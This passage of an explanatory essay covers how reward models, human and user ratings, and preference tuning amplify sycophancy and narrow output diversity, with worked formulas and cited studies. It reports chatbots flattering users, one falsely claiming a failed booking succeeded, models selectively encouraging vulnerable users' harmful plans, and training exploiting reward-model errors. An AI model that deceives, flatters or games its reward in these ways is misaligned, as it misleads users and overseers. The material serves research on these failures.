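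Suppose 40% of the reference model's answers agree with the false belief, and agreement receives one extra unit of reward, with all else equal. At β = 1, each agreeing answer's weight is multiplied by $e$, or about 2.72, relative to a correction. The share of answers that agree rises to (0.4 × 2.72)/(0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or 64%. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the share is 83%. The table adds two other values of β and a second reference model, which strongly favors the correct answer and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time.

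| Share agreeing before tuning | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 64% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly shifts a confident model, because the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model agreed before tuning. This is true when the reward gap is small compared with β, but at β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the confident model ends up agreeing almost every time.

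When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections and falls if they score lower. The change in agreement is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the *mean gap*, divided by β, where the mean gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. In the example at β = 10, that gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 1/10, or 2.4 percentage points.

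Under stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% are written well enough to score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at β = 1 its share rises from 40% to 48%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, its share falls to 19% because the excellent corrections get a multiplier of about 400. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could have the opposite effect.

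### From raters to the reward model

The mean gap depends on how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correction. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap for each pair is the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, and the mean gap is the average of these log-odds over all pairs. A gap of one unit, as in the example, means raters pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

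Shapira and colleagues call any rise above the reference model's level "amplification". The first section instead defines it as a rise above the level in the feedback. At β = 1, the example model agrees 64% of the time, which is more than before but less than the raters' 73%. At β = 0.5, it agrees 83% of the time, so it has amplified their bias.

Training on human ratings can make a chatbot agree with users less often even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are harmless and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 52% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.42 because the dangerous answers lose so heavily. Weak optimisation at β = 10 then lowers the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 39.5%. Shapira and colleagues prove that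 this reversal is possible even when agreement wins nearly every comparison.

But tuning can make agreement more common even when the mean gap is negative. In the same example at β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 50%. Tuning nearly eliminates the dangerous agreeing answers but produces more of the harmless-looking ones, which raters liked.

The proofs linking raters to rewards also rely on idealised assumptions: unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement, but the best-fitting reward model gives corrections the higher average score. Average log-odds that favour agreement guarantee it a higher average score only if they are large enough to outweigh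 the reward model's fitting error.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A company can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Here the change in the share of agreeing answers is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Raising $U$ to a high power leaves substantial weight only on answers near the top of the ranking, so agreement spreads if it is common there.

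If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the user would get a correction only when all $N$ answers were corrections. If each answer had a 40% chance of agreeing, the user would get an agreeing answer 64% of the time with two candidates and 87% of the time with four. The size of the score gap wouldn't matter, because best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking. In practice, answers also differ in other qualities, so the scores of the two groups overlap and the effect is smaller.

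### Reward gaps in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on question-answering prompts from SycophancyEval, in which the user suggests an answer or asks the model whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models then scored the answers.

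The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user had challenged an earlier answer. The net effect on a chatbot also depends on the size of each score gap and on how often the reference model already agrees with the user.

Some of the measured gap may come from style. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. The prompts are also not all clear tests of accuracy. In one, for example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

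The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree with or correct the user. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive mean gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. So a gap measured on artificially produced answers predicts whether selection will make ordinary answers agree more or less often. But the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so this result gives little evidence about whether human raters caused the gap.

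Shapira and colleagues also compared one language model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterward over the full set of prompts. That single comparison can't show which part of the training caused the increase.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tracked the effect during training. They had an AI model write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge that followed these instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies using instructions that favoured the opposite of each value.

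After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, some models agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts and others less often. The experiment supports the claim that rewards shape a model's behaviour, but it used no human raters.

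### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website that compares models, and Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader rated how far each answer validated what the user had said and whether the user's claim was valid. The last three rows of the table give the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

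| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

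Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter because raters like flattery. But a reward model might still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

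A modest preference can also have a large effect. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% that strong optimisation turned into 98% in the first section's example.

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with a false belief because it seems kinder, even if they know it is wrong, or because they share the belief and think the answer is correct. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are then certain to hold the belief the prompt expresses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent people, but they have not tested this.

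The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture but could have other causes. The three collections also differ in their raters, prompts, instructions and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt. A direct test would have both the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same answers.

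### Random and systematic error

The same reasoning explains why some rating errors do much more damage than others. Suppose careful raters prefer a frank answer to an agreeable one 60% of the time. If a random 20% of their choices are recorded in reverse, the frank answer wins 56% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). The score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, but the frank answer still scores higher.

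Now suppose that in a random 20% of comparisons, hurried raters always pick the agreeable answer. The frank answer then wins only 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, of comparisons, so the reward model scores agreement higher. At β = 0.1, a reference model that agreed half the time would agree 69% of the time after fine-tuning. Yet the hurried raters changed only 12% of the choices, because they would have picked the agreeable answer in some of their comparisons anyway.

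Collecting more ratings reduces the first kind of error. The measured win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and a tenth of a point with a million. With the second kind, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 48%.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that optimising a reward improves a model as long as the reward ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. Experiments also find that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with a quarter of its training labels randomised picked the better answer 80% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy was 76% with half the labels randomised and close to chance with all of them randomised.

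However, wrong labels can weaken a reward model's signal with little effect on its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped random labels in HH-RLHF and measured the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for one reward model and about 33% for a larger one, but accuracy fell by less than a percentage point when 10% were wrong. When half the labels were flipped, they carried no information, and picking the top-scoring answer out of 64 was no better than picking at random. The reward model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a company that watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

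Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random errors at the same rate. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while errors on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. This is worrying because people probably make most of their mistakes on close calls. Patterned errors can also defeat methods meant to cope with wrong labels. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF to favour shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels did worse than ordinary DPO at ranking the preferred answer higher.

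### Cognitive biases in raters

Psychologists have documented many errors that people make in the same direction, so averaging more people's answers would not correct them. In one example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

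Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated raters with such biases. Using about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Their language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training, but only 1.8% after ordinary training on the biased labels. Training had amplified the bias, since 25% of the labels favoured the correct answer. When the labels were evenly split, the model answered 47.9% correctly after the same training.

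Giving less weight to labels that an AI judge flagged as possibly biased raised the result for the three-to-one labels to 67.6%. The benefit depended on whether the judge could detect the bias. For the four biases it detected little better than chance, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point.

Real raters are unlikely to be wrong three times out of four across a whole data set, and there is less evidence about the biases they do have. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could systematically change what paid raters reward. It proposes ways to check this but does not establish the size of any effect.

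In a study by Wu, fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. This suggests that many of their choices rested on weak preferences, which a small change in wording or layout might reverse. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because an ordinary rating system would have recorded the original choice.

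*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found unstable ratings in existing data. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, people's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

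The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not look like random error. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but it could also remove people who sincerely see less harm in the prompts, which would replace one bias with another.

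## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' reactions?

Three published accounts describe what happened when companies trained chatbots on the reactions of ordinary users. OpenAI withdrew its model within days. One team at Meta found its chatbot saying goodbye for no reason, and another stopped using such reactions as a direct training target. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so these cases are evidence about a training method, not about current chatbots.

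### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In its fuller account, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The company thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither statement reports a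 test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, and the ratings signal scores it 0.5 lower. Reducing the main signal's weight from 80% to 60% turns the frank answer's lead of 0.14 into a deficit of 0.02. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the share of frank answers falls from 80% to 45%.

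The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts and in its *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up could do well just by earning them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy or built a pre-release test for it. The company released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

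OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, to add sycophancy tests and to give hands-on testing more weight.

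In its first statement, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That requires a way to measure long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer doesn't provide.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave proportionally more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week after that day. This is only a correlation. People who already like a product may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

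The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But it was poor at telling accurate from inaccurate answers. It also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

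Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. They gave the reward models for helpfulness and safety the same weights in all three versions (0.7 and 0.3) but varied the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
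| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The largest weight raised hearts by 28%. The smaller weight raised them by 9.7%, but that gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may have sent many.

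The goodbyes came from the training data, because people often give a heart as a conversation ends. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. If "bye" was about as common in the training conversations as in the baseline version's answers, it appeared in roughly 1.4% of the messages that got hearts. Both heart-trained versions used it more often than that, so they amplified the skew in the feedback. The version with the largest weight kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

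Yet the goodbyes can explain little of the gain in hearts. The version with the largest weight said "bye" in about 21,000 more answers per million than the baseline did. If those answers received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues identify as the main change. It was largest in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Hearts per answer could also rise without users being any happier if conversations got shorter, because each closing heart would be averaged over fewer answers.

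In the table, the largest weight lowered the helpfulness score by 16%, although Han and colleagues write in their summary that the gain came without a loss of helpfulness or safety. They considered the smaller weight a healthy compromise and suggested that future training reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

### Four biases in reactions to Meta's AI characters

A second Meta team worked on AI characters that people chat with for company and entertainment on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The team's stated goal was engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much the active users did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and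 19.4% in amount.

The main reward model learned from the choices of trained annotators. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict users' reactions, such as a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a reply within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the main reward model. The team still judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because it found four biases that training could exploit.

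Two of the biases come from the timing of users' reactions. Users often rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question, so the predictor learns to score a long answer above a useful question. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so it learns to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported.

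The other two let a predictor do well without judging the answer. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, so a predictor can often guess the rating from the topic alone. The predictors also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. If someone has been delighted for ten messages, a thumbs-up for the eleventh is weak evidence that the eleventh was good.

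A failed release added to the team's doubts. On prompts from live users, a reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. They do not show that the models of user reactions caused the failure, so the failed release is weaker evidence against user ratings than the four biases are.

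The team kept the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation, but only to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to a prompt, these predictions help select the best one, and that answer becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. Users' reactions still influence the next model, but less strongly. Choosing one of four answers can make any habit at most four times as common, so a phrase that appears in 1% of answers could reach 4%.

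That limit holds for a single round of selection. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps, and their chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. Ranking is safer than direct training only if the company limits the number of rounds or checks the results between them.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Those turns come from chats with previous versions, so a habit can pass from one version to the next without being rewarded.

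### Simulated users

Before these accounts appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulations to test how far such training could go (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations covered politics, personal support, travel bookings and advice on risky choices. The simulated users tended to reward agreement and good news, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to provide them. For example, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error.

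In a further test of personal support, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else, so the problem would hardly show in an average over all users.

The minority was easier to recognise than it would be in real life, because Williams and colleagues had another model write these users' backgrounds, with instructions to imply that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target such people, but it doesn't show how often training on ordinary ratings would lead to this.

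The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a language model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Researchers are now trying to make models learn continuously after release. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that do office and research tasks and get one piece of feedback on each. When idle, the assistant makes further attempts and scores them itself, using the user's feedback as a guide. This improved its later work. But the users were again simulated, and judged the work against detailed hidden criteria, which real users rarely have. If a real person praised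 a poor result, the mistake could distort the scores of several attempts instead of one.

### Who leaves ratings

Users rate very few answers. Hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in Han and colleagues' training data would take about 100 million messages. The Google developers described in the first section rated 0.6% of turns.

Users give heart reactions mainly when they are bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or doing personal writing. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from people who came for company or encouragement, but it applies what it learns to everyone.

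The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that a growing share carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs or taking over their value judgements and personal decisions. Changes in topic can't explain all of the increase, because the risk also rose within the high-risk topics. But the raters may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. A company that retrained on such data every few months could shift its chatbot's behaviour even if no one's preferences had changed.

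### Does approval match people's interests?

To see how common such conversations are in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues had an AI model classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If Claude's users resemble Meta's, people give the most approval in the areas where their approval is least reliable.

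As the first section explained, risky conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, except when users had acted on Claude's judgement and, often, regretted it. That exception offers limited reassurance because the classifier could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If someone sends a message that Claude wrote, regrets it the next day and never tells Claude, the conversation may still have a thumbs-up.

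Experiments give more direct evidence. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to receive agreeable or critical answers. In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

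| Agreeable compared with critical answers | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +43% and +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% and −28% | −10% |

People also preferred the agreeable answers. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the live experiment and one of the other two. In both, participants rated the agreeable answers 9% higher for quality, and rated their own likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher and their trust in it 6% to 9% higher. So in the imagined disputes, the reply that moved people away from the Reddit consensus also got better ratings.

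The comparison probably overstates the effect of ordinary sycophancy. In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they did.

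Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 chatbot models with human advisers. On general advice questions, 39% of the human replies that took a clear position endorsed the person's action. The researchers report a rate 48% higher for the models. Judging by their chart, this appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, which would be about 87%. In one example from the study, recounted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

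Another of their figures is harder to interpret. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Random guessing would give about the same rate, so the result could reflect poor moral judgement as much as a bias towards the user.

A bias in users' ratings does not necessarily reach the chatbot if the company's reward model does not have the same bias. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that took over a decision or confirmed a doubtful belief. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of picked answers that were problematic. So this reward model did not show the preference found in users' ratings, but it did not correct the chatbot's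 existing behaviour either. The AI that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### What users notice that paid raters miss

Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities, which is one reason to train chatbots on user feedback instead. User feedback also costs almost nothing to collect and includes situations that the guidelines don't cover.

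Nie and colleagues' model, for example, often answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi. They built training data from such failures in live conversations, and also had to correct their reward model, which favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. The failure rate on a difficult set of test prompts then fell from 75% to 1.5%. The annotators' comparisons had not prevented this fault and may have contributed to it, since the reward model learned from them.

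The GPT-4o incident is also a reason to listen to users. The fault got past OpenAI's tests and expert reviewers, and the company recognised it after two days of public use, partly through user feedback. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In both cases, people drew on evidence from real use to find a fault and then decided for themselves how the model should behave. For this purpose, a complaint only has to lead someone to a bad answer. Training a model to earn as much approval as possible requires much more of the feedback, because the reward has to rank all the answers correctly, including flattering ones that no user had seen before. Complaints still need checking, because some will be about justified refusals.

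## Why do a model's answers become more alike after preference tuning?

Tuned models often have low *output diversity*, meaning that their answers to the same open question differ little. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked for a city.

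Preference tuning pushes a model toward similar answers because raters like familiar wording, the training objective concentrates the model's output on the highest-scoring answers, and a single reward model averages the preferences of people who disagree. But in the case that researchers have traced most closely, the largest loss of variety came before preference tuning, when the model trained on answers written by other models.

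### How alike are the answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They represented each answer's meaning as a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

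Random pairs are a poor baseline for similarity, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that met the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if their ideas differed. However, pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

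The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% mentioned a river. Only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and many other comparisons, such as a glacier, were rarer. These answers don't fit the two-cluster description, but they were still much alike, since four in five used the same image and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who might well choose rivers too.

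### Where in training diversity falls

Comparing the same model before and after each stage shows what tuning contributes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made this comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every intermediate version. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Three lines of models start from the same base model. Think models reason in writing before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

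| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity in both model lines that used it. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, which probably explains its large loss. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

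The last stage, reinforcement learning, in some cases reduced diversity much more than the average. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

The tuned models' answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. When the Think model wrote stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Checking only for repeated phrases would have missed this growing similarity in meaning.

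Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar order of events in two other model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They asked for random numbers in 100 phrasings. The base models' most common digit depended on the phrasing, with one producing mostly sevens and another mostly ones. After supervised fine-tuning, all the phrasings gave nearly the same mix of numbers, close to a mix that one of them had already produced in the base model. Preference tuning then concentrated the answers further on the most common numbers in that mix. The close match to the base model is less surprising with 100 phrasings to search, but the agreement between phrasings after fine-tuning doesn't depend on that search.

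### Raters prefer familiar wording

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this *typicality bias* to their comparisons of answers. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the reference model, and split the reward into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

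Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the first section's formula for the tuned model gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so tuning raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, much as DPO did with items' shares of a click log. Suppose the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The power is then 6, and the shares become about 92% and 8%. Raters with an α of 0.5 would pick the more typical answer only 55% of the time, so tuning has amplified a slight bias.

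To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and at 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

These numbers can't go straight into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-answer α of 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the power is about 1.06, and the split of 60% to 40% becomes 61% to 39%. The bias can still matter when long answers differ a lot in typicality. If one answer's tokens are on average 1.65 times as probable as the other's, its reward is higher by 0.29, and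 tuning multiplies its odds by about 17.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more typical, in which case part of α reflects sound judgement rather than bias. In four further data sets, raters preferred the more typical answer 54% to 62% of the time, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and AI models supplied some of the ratings. So raters probably have a typicality bias, but I doubt it is the main cause of uniform answers, since it can't explain the diversity that Olmo lost before preference tuning began.

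### Small gaps in score

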